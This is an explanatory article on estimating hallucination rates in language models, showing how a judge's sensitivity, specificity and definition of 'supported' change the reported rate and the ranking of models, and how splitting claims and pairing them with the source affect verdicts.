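# Measuring hallucination by checking claims against a source document, and how a weak judge distorts the rate

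## What the hallucination rate measures and how judge errors enter it

A language model hallucinates when it generates text that reads well but is unsupported. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the most common definition of hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". When a model has a definite source to work from, such as a news article to summarise or search results to answer from, anyone can estimate how often it hallucinates by checking its text against that source. Doing this by hand is slow, so developers and researchers usually give the source and the text to a second model, the judge, and ask it whether the source supports the text. In papers and on leaderboards, they report the share of claims or answers that the judge marks unsupported as the hallucination rate. This rate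 depends on both how much the first model made up and how much of that the judge caught.

Take an invented notice as the source:

> The Harbour Street library reopened on 3 March 2025 after an eleven-month renovation. The city council paid most of the £2.1 million cost.

A model, asked what happened to the library, answers:

> The Harbour Street library reopened in March 2025. The renovation took two years. It added a reading room for children.

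| Claim | Relation to the source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The library reopened in March 2025 | Entailment: it follows from the source | Supported |
| The renovation took two years | Contradiction: the source gives eleven months | Unsupported |
| The renovation added a children's reading room | Neutral: nothing in the source bears on it | Unsupported |

The labels in the middle column belong to natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. To check for hallucination, one puts the source in the premise's place and the claim in the hypothesis's. Ji and colleagues call the two-year renovation an intrinsic hallucination, because it conflicts with the source, and the reading room an extrinsic one, because the source can neither confirm nor refute it. Most hallucination rates count both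 alike. By that count two of the three claims are unsupported, a rate of 67%. (Someone who counts whole answers would get 100%, since the one answer contains at least one unsupported claim.)

### Support is not truth

The reading room may well exist, but checking the claim against the notice cannot settle that and isn't meant to. Consistency with the given source is usually called faithfulness, and agreement with the world is called factuality. A rate that comes from comparing claims with a source measures only faithfulness.

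*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example of a claim that is true but not supported by its source. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but it did not give the year of the election. The journalist's own one-sentence summary and a language model's summary both gave the year as 2016. The year is correct, but it is still a hallucination under a source-based definition.

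This is common. Maynez and colleagues had annotators read 500 such BBC articles, each with five summaries, one by the journalist and four by models. The annotators agreed on unsupported content in 76.9% of the journalists' summaries and 73.1% of the best model's. The journalists' unsupported details were presumably mostly true. Each journalist's "summary" was really the sentence that introduced the article, so it included details that the rest of the text never repeated. But when the annotators looked up the material that the models had added from outside the source, over 90% of it was wrong. Lack of support in the source was therefore a fairly good sign of falsehood in the models' summaries, but a poor one in the journalists'.

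A claim can contradict its source and still be true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a context containing the sentence "Google was founded in 2001" and an answer that gives 1998. The answer is correct but unfaithful to the context, and a model that repeated the wrong date would pass the check.

The gap between the rate of factual errors and the rate of unsupported answers depends on how much the source covers. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, 300 from each of three models. A human annotator labelled each answer for factual correctness, and an NLI model judged whether the dataset's short reference answer entailed it. The human annotator labelled 38% to 51% of answers as hallucinated, depending on which model wrote them, while the NLI model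 labelled about 96% as hallucinated for all three. A reference answer of a few words entails hardly anything beyond itself, so an answer that added a correct date or a sentence of background counted as unsupported. Much of the gap exists because the two sets of labels measure different things, and a better judge of entailment would not close that part of the gap. Valjakka and colleagues note that faithfulness to the source is still often what people want to know in summarisation and in answering from retrieved documents.

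The rest of the argument takes faithfulness as the target. The true rate is the share of claims that careful human readers, working to the same definition, would mark unsupported. (What "supported" demands of a claim varies between datasets and prompts, and the true rate varies with it.)

### Where the labels came from and what a judge outputs

The task of checking a claim against a text is older than the language models that now perform it. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini set it up as a research competition on what they called textual entailment, described in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). Each item paired a text, typically one sentence long, with a shorter hypothesis, and the competing systems had to answer true or false to whether the text entailed the hypothesis. For example, "Chrétien visited Peugeot's newly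 renovated car factory" entails "Peugeot manufactures cars". The standard is what an ordinary reader would conclude, which is looser than logical proof. Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues explain in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* that the reader may use background knowledge to get from the text to the hypothesis, but if that knowledge alone establishes the hypothesis, the text does not entail it.

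Early datasets held fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced one that was large enough, the Stanford corpus, or SNLI. Crowd workers saw a photo caption without the photo and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Given "Two dogs are running through a field", a worker could write "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". This produced 570,152 pairs, divided equally among the three labels. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used the same method to build a corpus of 433,000 pairs, called MultiNLI or MNLI, with sentences from ten genres,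 including fiction, government reports and telephone calls.

SNLI and MultiNLI consist of sentence pairs, with premises averaging 14 and 22 tokens respectively (a token is a word or part of one). The library notice would be a long premise by that standard, and a contract or a research paper is very different from what the workers saw. According to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), the first researchers to try NLI on summaries, in 2019, found that training on the standard corpora transferred poorly. A year later, Maynez and colleagues got somewhat better results with a classifier trained on MultiNLI. Its scores had a moderate correlation of 0.43 with their annotators' judgements of faithfulness, while older measures based on word overlap did not get above 0.20. Models trained this way are still in use, for example as the NLI detector in *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection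 methods.

The two main kinds of judge are now small classifiers trained for the task and general language models given written instructions. The largest model in *MiniCheck* (2024), a classifier, takes a document and a claim and returns a score. A score above 0.5 means the claim is supported, and any other score means it is unsupported. Its training data merged contradiction and neutral into a single class. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instead prompts a general language model with a source document and one sentence from a summary, and asks for a 1 if the sentence is faithful and a 0 if it isn't. *FaithLens* (2025) uses three labels ("Attributable", "Not Attributable" and "Contradictory") but counts the last two as hallucination. Judges usually end up giving each claim one of two verdicts, and the hallucination rate is a count of those verdicts.

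The quality of a judge's verdicts depends heavily on its context window and its parameter count. The context window is the most text, in tokens, that the judge can take in at once, so a source longer than that won't fit in a single pass. The parameter count is the number of adjustable values that training sets. It is a rough proxy for how well the judge can reason about what it has read, since training data and instructions matter too. MiniCheck's largest model has 770 million parameters, while large general models have hundreds of billions. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on five NLI benchmarks. On four of them, accuracy rose at each step up in size.

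### Two ways to be wrong

A judge can pass an unsupported claim or flag a supported one. A confusion table is the usual way to show these errors. Unsupported is the "positive" class, as in a medical test where positive means that the disease is present.

| | Judge marks it unsupported | Judge marks it supported |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly unsupported** | Caught (true positive) | Missed (false negative, or false entailment) |
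| **Truly supported** | False alarm (false positive) | Correctly passed (true negative) |

Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of the top row that the judge catches. Specificity, *c*, is the share of the bottom row that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. Some papers take "supported" or "correct" as the positive class, which swaps the meanings of *s* and *c*. It is therefore worth checking which class a paper uses before putting its figures into another paper's formula.

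The reported rate follows from these by adding up the left-hand column. Write *t* for the true rate. A fraction *t* of the claims are truly unsupported, and the judge flags a share *s* of them, which contributes *t* × *s*. The remaining 1 − *t* are fine, but the judge flags a share 1 − *c* of them by mistake. So, apart from the luck of the sample:

reported rate = *t* × *s* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *c*)

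*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the "classical misclassification relationship", and epidemiologists used it on diagnostic tests long before anyone had a language model to judge. (Anyone who knows *s* and *c* can also solve it for *t*.)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, so the true rate is 20%. A strong judge with *s* = 0.90 and *c* = 0.95 correctly flags 180 of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 supported ones. That makes 220 flagged claims and a reported rate of 22%, which is close enough for most purposes. A weak judge with *s* = 0.20 and *c* = 0.98 correctly flags 40 claims and wrongly flags 16, for a total of 56 and a reported rate of 5.6%. For the same system, the weak judge's reported rate is almost three quarters lower than the strong judge's.

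Both pairs of numbers are plausible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% for a GPT-5.4 judge, though that judge was deciding whether two reviewers' comments were similar, not checking claims. *Catching One in Five* (2026) finds a recall (sensitivity) of only about 0.2 for a judge that monitored transaction agents in production. That figure is based on patterns of failure rather than single turns of conversation, so it indicates only the order of magnitude.

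### What happens to comparisons

It helps to rearrange the formula so that the true rate appears only once:

reported rate = (1 − *c*) + *t* × (*s* + *c* − 1)

This is a straight line that runs from 1 − *c* when no claims are unsupported to *s* when all of them are. With the weak judge, the measured rate therefore stays between 2% and 20%, reaching 20% only if the system fabricated every claim.

Whether a judge overstates or understates the hallucination rate depends on the true rate. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the true rate at which false alarms and misses cancel, which in the present notation is (1 − *c*) / (2 − *s* − *c*). Below this crossing point, there are so many supported claims that false alarms outnumber misses, and the reported rate is too high. Above it, misses outnumber false alarms and the reported rate is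 too low. The crossing point for the strong judge is 33%, which is why it reported a true rate of 20% as 22%. For the weak judge, the crossing point is 2.4%, so that judge will understate the rate of nearly any system worth testing.

The slope of the line, *s* + *c* − 1, is called Youden's J, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes as a standard summary of a test's quality. The measured gap between two systems is the true gap multiplied by this slope. Suppose two systems have true rates of 10% and 30%. With the strong judge, whose slope is 0.85, the measured rates are 13.5% and 30.5%, a gap of 17 points. With the weak judge, whose slope is 0.18, they are 3.8% and 7.4%, a gap of 3.6 points. On a test of a few hundred claims, chance alone could hide a difference that small.

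A leaderboard that only ranks the two systems still has them in the right order if the judge has the same *s* and *c* for both. These values may differ between systems, because models write differently and a judge can be less accurate on one style than another.

The data from Valjakka and colleagues include a case where this went badly wrong. One of their judges, Llama-3-8B, was told to look for factual errors. The figures below are calculated from its published error counts, with 300 answers per row. Their GPT-5.4 judge, which had the same instructions, is included for comparison. These judges checked factual correctness rather than support by a source, but the arithmetic is the same.

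| Model that wrote the answers | Rate by human labels | Llama-3-8B's sensitivity | Llama-3-8B's specificity | Rate reported by Llama-3-8B | Rate reported by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 49% | 94% | 22.3% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 37% | 92% | 20.7% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 24% | 99% | 12.7% | 58.7% |

The small judge, Llama-3-8B, ranks the three models in the reverse of the order given by the human labels. Mistral-7B has the highest hallucination rate by the human labels and the lowest by Llama-3-8B's, because the judge missed 117 of Mistral's 153 bad answers. GPT-5.4 overstates Mistral's rate by almost 8 points but still ranks the three models correctly. These results come from one small judge and one prompt, and in the middle row the judge was marking its own answers, so a full reversal may not happen every time. They do show that a model can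 have a low reported rate because the judge has trouble detecting its errors.

### Precision, recall and plain accuracy

Many papers give precision and recall for a judge and leave out specificity. Recall is *s*. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are unsupported. There is a version of the formula for these as well. The caught claims make up a fraction *t* × recall of all claims, and they also make up a fraction reported rate × precision, since both expressions count the top left cell of the table. Setting the two equal gives:

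reported rate = true rate × recall / precision

For the weak judge at a true rate of 20%, precision is 40 out of 56, or 71%, and 20% × 0.20 / 0.71 is again 5.6%. The reported rate is correct when recall and precision are equal, even if both are low. A judge with 60% for both gets the rate right but misjudges many individual claims. When recall is lower than precision, the reported rate is too low.

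A judge can therefore have high precision and still miss many hallucinations. Llama-3-8B flagged 38 of the Mistral answers, and 36 of those flags were correct. Someone who audited the judge by reading only the flagged answers would have found it right 95% of the time, but would not have seen the 117 hallucinated answers it passed.

The precision in the identity depends on the true rate, so a precision figure from one dataset does not carry over to another with a different share of unsupported claims. If the same weak judge is used on a system where only 5% of claims are unsupported, its precision falls from 71% to 34%, even though it treats each kind of claim the same way as before. Sensitivity and specificity are more likely to carry over, but the Mistral row shows that they don't always.

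Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even worse. *MiniCheck* notes that most generated statements are correct, and when that is so, a judge can score well by passing every claim. If 5% of claims are unsupported, such a judge is 95% accurate, yet it would report a hallucination rate of zero for any system. The strong judge from above scores slightly lower on the same claims, at 94.75%. Balanced accuracy ranks the two correctly, giving the strong judge 92.5% and the judge that passes everything 50%, the same as random guessing.

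## Deciding what counts as supported

Before running a judge, an evaluator has to decide what "supported" will mean. Readers who know a source equally well can still disagree about a claim if they have different rules for what a reader may add to the source. Suppose a second model reads the notice about the Harbour Street library and writes four sentences:

| Claim | What a reader must add to the notice | Literal rule | Rewording and inference allowed | Common knowledge allowed too |
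|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refurbishment took eleven months | A synonym for "renovation" | Unsupported | Supported | Supported |
| The council paid more than £1 million | Arithmetic: "most" of £2.1 million is over half of it | Unsupported | Supported | Supported |
| The library reopened on a Monday | A calendar for 2025 | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |
| The renovation added a children's reading room | Local news, if it is true at all | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

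A judge that made no mistakes would report a hallucination rate of 100% under the literal rule, 50% under the middle one and 25% under the most lenient.

### Whether neutral claims count

The measured hallucination rate depends heavily on whether neutral claims count as hallucinations. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025), annotators labeled 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries. About 3% of the sentences contradicted the document. Another 12% were "Fabricated", meaning that neither the document nor outside knowledge supported them. A further 9% were "Out-Dependent", meaning that the document entails them only when combined with outside knowledge. For example, one document mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. Readers would see that as a paraphrase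 only if they knew that Masters winners receive a green jacket, and most would have to look it up.

Fabricated and Out-Dependent sentences are both neutral in NLI terms. The same human labels therefore give a hallucination rate of 3% if only contradictions count, 15% if fabrications count as well, and 24% if every neutral sentence counts.

Counting only contradictions as hallucinations makes sense when the user wants the model to add what it knows, as when a tutor explains a textbook passage. For summaries and answers based on documents, it would miss most invented claims, because the source rarely contradicts them.

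### Inference, common knowledge and rewording

Guidelines have long differed on how much background knowledge a reader may use. The early entailment competitions allowed some. The annotation instructions in *FEQA* (2020), a method for checking summaries, told workers to "avoid using general knowledge". Nobody can follow that instruction strictly, because reading any text requires general knowledge.

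Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, propose a more usable test, which is whether a "generic hearer" would agree that "according to the source, [claim]". In one of their examples, the source gives George Harrison's date of birth and then the release date of "his debut solo album", and the claim is that Harrison was 25 when it came out. The claim passes, although a reader has to subtract the dates and assume that "his" refers to Harrison. In a harder example, the source lists the running times of three films, and the claim gives 558 minutes as the total for the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy. The sum is right, but a reader also has to know that those three films make up the trilogy, and not everyone does.

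This test is hard to apply because real annotators aren't generic, as the green jacket example shows. Models and people may also differ on what counts as supported. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models with human volunteers and crowd workers on 30 short texts. The models were more cautious than people about unstated inferences in social situations, but less cautious in short factual texts. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an instruction to accept "reasonable inferences" needs examples with it.

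Synonyms should nearly always pass. Converting between units with a fixed ratio, such as miles and kilometres, takes only arithmetic, but converting pounds to dollars requires a fact about the world, the exchange rate on a given day. The judging instructions in *LOOMSUM* (2026), which covers summaries of long reports containing tables, allow "numerically equivalent surface forms" to match but require the right unit, entity and reporting period. They also require more evidence for a claim that one thing caused another than for a claim that the two happened together. Whether rounding is acceptable depends on context. "About £2 million" is a fair account of the library's bill, but the same rounding could be an error in an audit.

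The main argument for strict rules is that different people can apply them consistently and that they catch inventions that merely sound plausible. But strict rules also penalise useful text, and a model trained to satisfy them may copy sentences and avoid sensible conclusions. Lenient rules come closer to what readers want, but the judge must also know the relevant facts and tell a sound inference from a guess.

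A ban on outside knowledge can also be hard to enforce. Ding and colleagues included their definition of Out-Dependent sentences in the prompt, but the language models they tested still recognised few of these sentences, mostly labelling them as supported. If a model's training data covers what a green jacket means in golf, the model may label a sentence that relies on that meaning as supported, even though the document never explains it.

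### Where annotators disagree

Some evaluators use more than two labels for claims. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses four labels for 750 summaries, which ten models wrote from 75 passages. The examples here apply those labels to the library notice.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The passage supports it | The library reopened in March 2025 |
| Benign | A clear hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept it | The library reopened on a Monday |
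| Questionable | People may disagree about whether it is a hallucination | The library was closed for eleven months |
| Unwanted | The passage contradicts it, or it is neither inferable from the passage nor factual | The renovation took two years |

(The closure is questionable because the notice gives the length of the renovation, and the library may have shut earlier.)

Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.749 with two categories, "consistent" and "unwanted". It fell to 0.679 when "benign" was added as a third category, and to 0.582 when the third category was "questionable" instead and "benign" counted as "consistent". Most of the annotators specialized in detecting hallucinations, but agreement was sometimes as low as 0 when they worked alone, before a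 second round in which they discussed their differences.

Some of this disagreement comes from the labels themselves, since "questionable" means that people disagree. Ding and colleagues also argue that the two middle definitions are too vague. In one of their examples, the passage mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and the summary gives the year as 2014. All the original annotators marked the summary as consistent, although the date has to come from outside the passage. Ding and colleagues' own label, Out-Dependent, relies less on personal judgment because annotators who chose it had to cite a web page that supplied the missing information.

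The treatment of the middle labels changes both the rates and the ranking of models. These are the shares of summaries that count as hallucinated for four of the ten models, with each model's rank in brackets:

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted and questionable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% (1) | 53% (1) | 67% (2) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% (2) | 53% (1) | 61% (1) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48% (3) | 55% (3) | 68% (3) |
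| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 48% (3) | 61% (4) | 83% (7) |

These rates are high and don't describe ordinary use, because the benchmark concentrates on summaries that automatic detectors disagreed about. Comparing the columns is still informative, because Claude-3.5-Sonnet ties for third place if benign additions are acceptable but drops to seventh if they aren't.

Borderline items are common in other benchmarks too. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) screened 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks and judged 9.1% ambiguous and another 6.7% mislabelled. Some items were ambiguous because it was unclear how much knowledge to assume (does a reader know that H₂O is water?) or how precise a match had to be (does "1000" match "1000.3"?). Others involved a full name that the document never gives. When the researchers removed the ambiguous items and corrected the labels, the 7-billion-parameter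 version of MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine judges.

### How far a definition can move the rate

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a clinical note from each of 100 transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients. A judge then checked the notes under two sets of criteria. Under the first, any claim that the conversation did not directly state counted as hallucinated, and the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. The judge flagged "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril, and "nausea without emesis" because the patient had used the word "vomiting". It also flagged a diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease, which the doctor had never named, although the patient had burning stomach pain and took ibuprofen daily.

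Under the second set of criteria, the judge accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names and inferences that a trained clinician would draw. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. In the paper's worked example, both versions of the judge still caught an invented family history of colorectal cancer.

The definition may not account for the whole drop, because the second judge, unlike the first, could also consult a medical knowledge base and check each claim against facts from every part of the conversation. The judge and the annotators may also have flagged different claims, even though the judge's result closely matched the human average. Some of what the lenient criteria accepted is debatable. For example, one note suggested a referral to a specialist if symptoms persisted. Clinical guidelines recommend this, but the doctor had not mentioned it, so someone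 who reads the note as a record of the doctor's plan might well call it a hallucination.

Still, changing the definition can move the rate about as much as changing the judge. The 26-point drop is about as large as the gap in the data from Valjakka and colleagues between the rates for Llama-3-8B's answers with Llama-3-8B as the judge and with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, ran a cleaner comparison, using the same judge and texts throughout. They used 160 responses that human annotators had already checked against their sources, half of them faithful. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a free-form verdict, it passed 81% of the faithful responses and caught 88% of the hallucinated ones. When it answered ten strict yes-or-no questions, with a single "no" enough to fail a response, it passed 41% and caught 95%. With this even split, those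 figures imply reported hallucination rates of 54% and 77%. One of the ten questions ruled out any conclusion that went beyond what the source directly supported, and it alone failed more than half of the faithful question-answering responses.

Part of the strictness came from the one-strike rule. When the judge read the same ten points as a single paragraph, it passed 75% of the faithful responses. In a separate test on synthetic security reports, Asgari and colleagues found that swapping one Claude model for another changed the pass rate by only a few percentage points under most sets of instructions. All three models were capable, so the result doesn't show that a weak judge with good instructions would do as well.

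### A verdict rule that ignored neutral

The step that turns a judge's scores into a verdict can also fail to apply the definition. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tested an NLI classifier on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. The correct answer for 1,025 of them was "not enough evidence", which corresponds to the NLI label "neutral". The pipeline labelled 978 of those incorrectly, 447 as supported and 531 as contradicted.

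For each claim, the pipeline selected the five most relevant sentences of the source, and the classifier gave each sentence a probability of entailment, contradiction and neutral. The pipeline then added up the entailment probabilities, weighted by relevance, did the same for contradiction, and calculated:

entailment share = entailment total / (entailment total + contradiction total)

The pipeline ignored the neutral probability and rescaled the entailment and contradiction probabilities into shares that add up to 1. It returned "support" if the entailment share was at least 0.52, "contradict" if the contradiction share was at least 0.52, and "not enough evidence" only if the entailment share fell between 0.48 and 0.52. For one claim, the neutral probability was 97%, and the remaining 3% split 55 to 45 in favour of entailment (roughly 1.7% against 1.3%), so the pipeline returned "support".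 In 61.5% of the 978 errors, the neutral probability was above 90%.

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues had left neutral out on purpose, so that four irrelevant sentences could not outweigh one that supported or contradicted the claim. They had also tried a rule that took the highest entailment and contradiction probabilities across the five sentences and required at least 0.50 to call a claim supported or contradicted. That rule would have labelled most strongly neutral claims "not enough evidence". It scored worse on the claims they used for tuning, but all of those were either supported or contradicted, so answering "not enough evidence" could only lower the score.

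If the hallucination rate counts neutral claims as hallucinations, the 447 "support" verdicts on neutral claims are false entailments. The 531 "contradict" verdicts still count those claims as unsupported, but for the wrong reason, which brings sensitivity on neutral claims to 56%. If the rate counts only contradictions, all 531 are false alarms.

### A definition to start from

The instructions should make both judges and human checkers assess each claim separately, because people who rate a whole text tend to forgive a single error. *Averaging Bias* examines a benchmark of 20,000 news summaries and finds that in 14% of those labelled faithful, five different judges all flagged at least one sentence. An annotator reviewed 27 of the flagged sentences and found that 24 were unfaithful.

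An evaluator could use the definition below for summaries and for answers based on documents. The definition mentions a list, which in a specialist field might contain equivalent drug names or standard abbreviations.

> Judge each claim separately. A claim is supported if a careful reader who has only the source would agree that "according to the source, [claim]". The reader may rely on the ordinary meaning of words, arithmetic, fixed unit conversions, harmless rounding, and inferences that the source leaves no reasonable room to doubt. The reader may not rely on outside knowledge, even if it is correct, unless it is on the attached list. Every other claim is unsupported, whether the source contradicts it or does not settle it. Record which of the two applies, and note any unsupported claim that would be supported if common knowledge were added to the source.

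## From a generated text to a rate: splitting, pairing, scoring and counting

Once an evaluator has settled on a definition, they still have to turn the generated text into a rate. They split the text into claims, make each claim understandable on its own, pair it with some or all of the source, get a score from the judge, turn the scores into verdicts and count the verdicts. The same judge can produce a rate far below or far above the true one, depending on how the evaluator carries out these steps.

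### Splitting the text into claims

The sentence is the easiest unit to use, but one sentence can contain several facts. "The library reopened in March 2025 after a two-year renovation" is half right, and a judge that must give it one verdict may go by the half that matches the source. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this pattern among its pipeline's errors. When the splitter left a multi-part statement whole, the checking model tended to call it supported on evidence for only part of it.

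Most current pipelines therefore ask a language model to break the text into smaller claims. The splitter must not correct mistakes in the text, because a corrected mistake never reaches the judge. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) describe a pipeline called HallDetect in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*. It instructs its splitter to copy each claim exactly, "even if it appears implausible, incorrect, or contradictory".

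Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". It divides into one claim per state, but could be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Where the splitter stops affects the rate. Suppose a model writes that the Harbour Street library reopened in March 2025 and that the renovation took two years, and one of these two claims is unsupported. A splitter that also lists the supported claims "There is a library on Harbour Street", "The library had been closed" and "The library had a renovation" lowers the rate from 50% to 20%, although the model's answer is the same.

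Metropolitansky and Larson ran four splitting methods, all using GPT-4o, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. The number of extracted claims ranged from 7,420 with VeriScore to 27,717 with DnD. Much of the difference came from which sentences the methods skipped. Human annotators found a factual claim in 63% of the sentences. VeriScore extracted at least one claim from only 68% of those sentences. DnD did so for nearly all of them, but also for 97% of the sentences that contained no factual claim.

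About 11% of DnD's claims did not follow from the sentence and context they came from, compared with 1% for VeriScore and 1% for Claimify, which is Metropolitansky and Larson's own method. If the source doesn't support such a claim either, it counts against the model that wrote the answer, although the splitter introduced the error. A poor splitter could therefore raise a hallucination rate by as much as 11 points. Splitters can avoid such errors. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two authors checked 410 extracted claims against the 15 answers they came from and found only one that misstated its answer.

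Smaller units do not always give better verdicts. *REFCHECKER* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) had seven checkers judge 2,100 answers in units of different sizes, and combined the verdicts into one label per answer. It scored the labels by macro-F1, which balances precision and recall for each label (entailment, neutral or contradiction) and averages the results. Checking sentence by sentence scored about 5 points higher than checking whole answers. Splitting the sentences into short phrases lost 3.5 of those points, partly because the phrases overlapped. Triplets of subject, relation and object, such as (library, reopened in, March 2025), did best, scoring about 10 points higher than whole answers.

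### Making each claim stand alone

The last sentence of the first library answer was "It added a reading room for children". Without the sentence before it, the judge can't resolve "it", so the splitter has to write "The renovation added a reading room for children". Even the careful splitter in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification* left 13 of its 410 claims (3.2%) impossible to interpret without the surrounding text.

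Claimify first removes anything that nobody could verify, then looks for ambiguity, and then splits the sentence, adding missing context in square brackets: "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". For "They will update the policy next year", Claimify needs to identify who "they" are, which policy is meant, and which year. If the question and the surrounding text don't make all three clear, it discards the whole sentence. This is safer than guessing, but it removes the sentence from both the numerator and the denominator of the rate, so a model that writes vaguely will have less of its text checked.

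An extracted claim can also lose context without looking incomplete. In another of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence reports that John Smith supported government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". If the evidence also describes Smith opposing the regulation of healthcare, a judge could mark the claim as contradicted, although nothing in the evidence conflicts with the original sentence.

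The source also contains pronouns, which Oukelmoun and colleagues name as the main bottleneck in HallDetect. When the pipeline cuts the source into pieces, a "she" can end up in a different piece from the name it refers to, and the judge then flags contradictions that aren't there.

### Pairing claims with the source

The evaluator must also decide how much of the source to show the judge with each claim. Early attempts to use NLI models on summaries covered both extremes, with poor results.

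In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) compared every sentence of a summary with every sentence of the news article. They kept the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence, averaged these to score the summary, and picked the highest-scoring of several candidate summaries. On test articles, picking with ESIM, an NLI model, raised the share of incorrect summaries from 26% to 29%. A stronger model, BERT, cut the share from 42.1% to 28.0% on a separate validation sample, but every article in that sample had at least one correct candidate, so a perfect judge would have reached zero.

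In one example from Falke and colleagues, an article said that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. A generated sentence falsely said that "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five NLI models gave this sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%. The researchers suspected that the models were relying on words shared by the article and the sentence.

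Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, argued that comparing single sentences is not enough, because a summary sentence may draw on several parts of an article. So they gave the judge the whole article with each summary sentence. A BERT model trained on MultiNLI then reached a balanced accuracy of 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Their own model, FactCC, reached 74.2%. It was also based on BERT, but they trained it on article sentences that a program had paraphrased or corrupted, for example by swapping names and numbers.

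Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, went back to sentence pairs and showed that they could work. Their method, SummaC, builds a table of entailment probabilities. This is their example, with a document of four sentences and a summary of three:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
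| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest in column** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The highest value in each column is the strongest support that any one document sentence gives to that column's summary sentence. The first two summary sentences have strong support and the third has none. When an NLI model was given the whole document and the whole summary at once, it gave a 0.91 probability that the document entailed the summary, even though the third sentence was unsupported.

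Laban and colleagues then varied the size of the pieces and measured balanced accuracy on six sets of news summaries with human labels. They tested two NLI models, one trained on MultiNLI and the other on both MultiNLI and VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset. The simple version of SummaC averages the column maxima. Because a maximum depends on a single score, which may be a fluke, they also built a trained version. It sorts each column's scores into 50 bands from 0 to 1 and learns how much weight to give the number of scores in each band.

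| Document read as | Summary read as | MultiNLI, simple | MultiNLI, trained | With VitaminC, simple | With VitaminC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Full text | 56.4% | n/a | 72.1% | n/a |
| Full text | Sentences | 57.4% | n/a | 73.1% | n/a |
| Two-sentence blocks | Sentences | 71.2% | 73.5% | 72.5% | 74.7% |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3% | 73.0% | 72.1% | 74.4% |
| Sentences | Full text | 58.7% | 61.1% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

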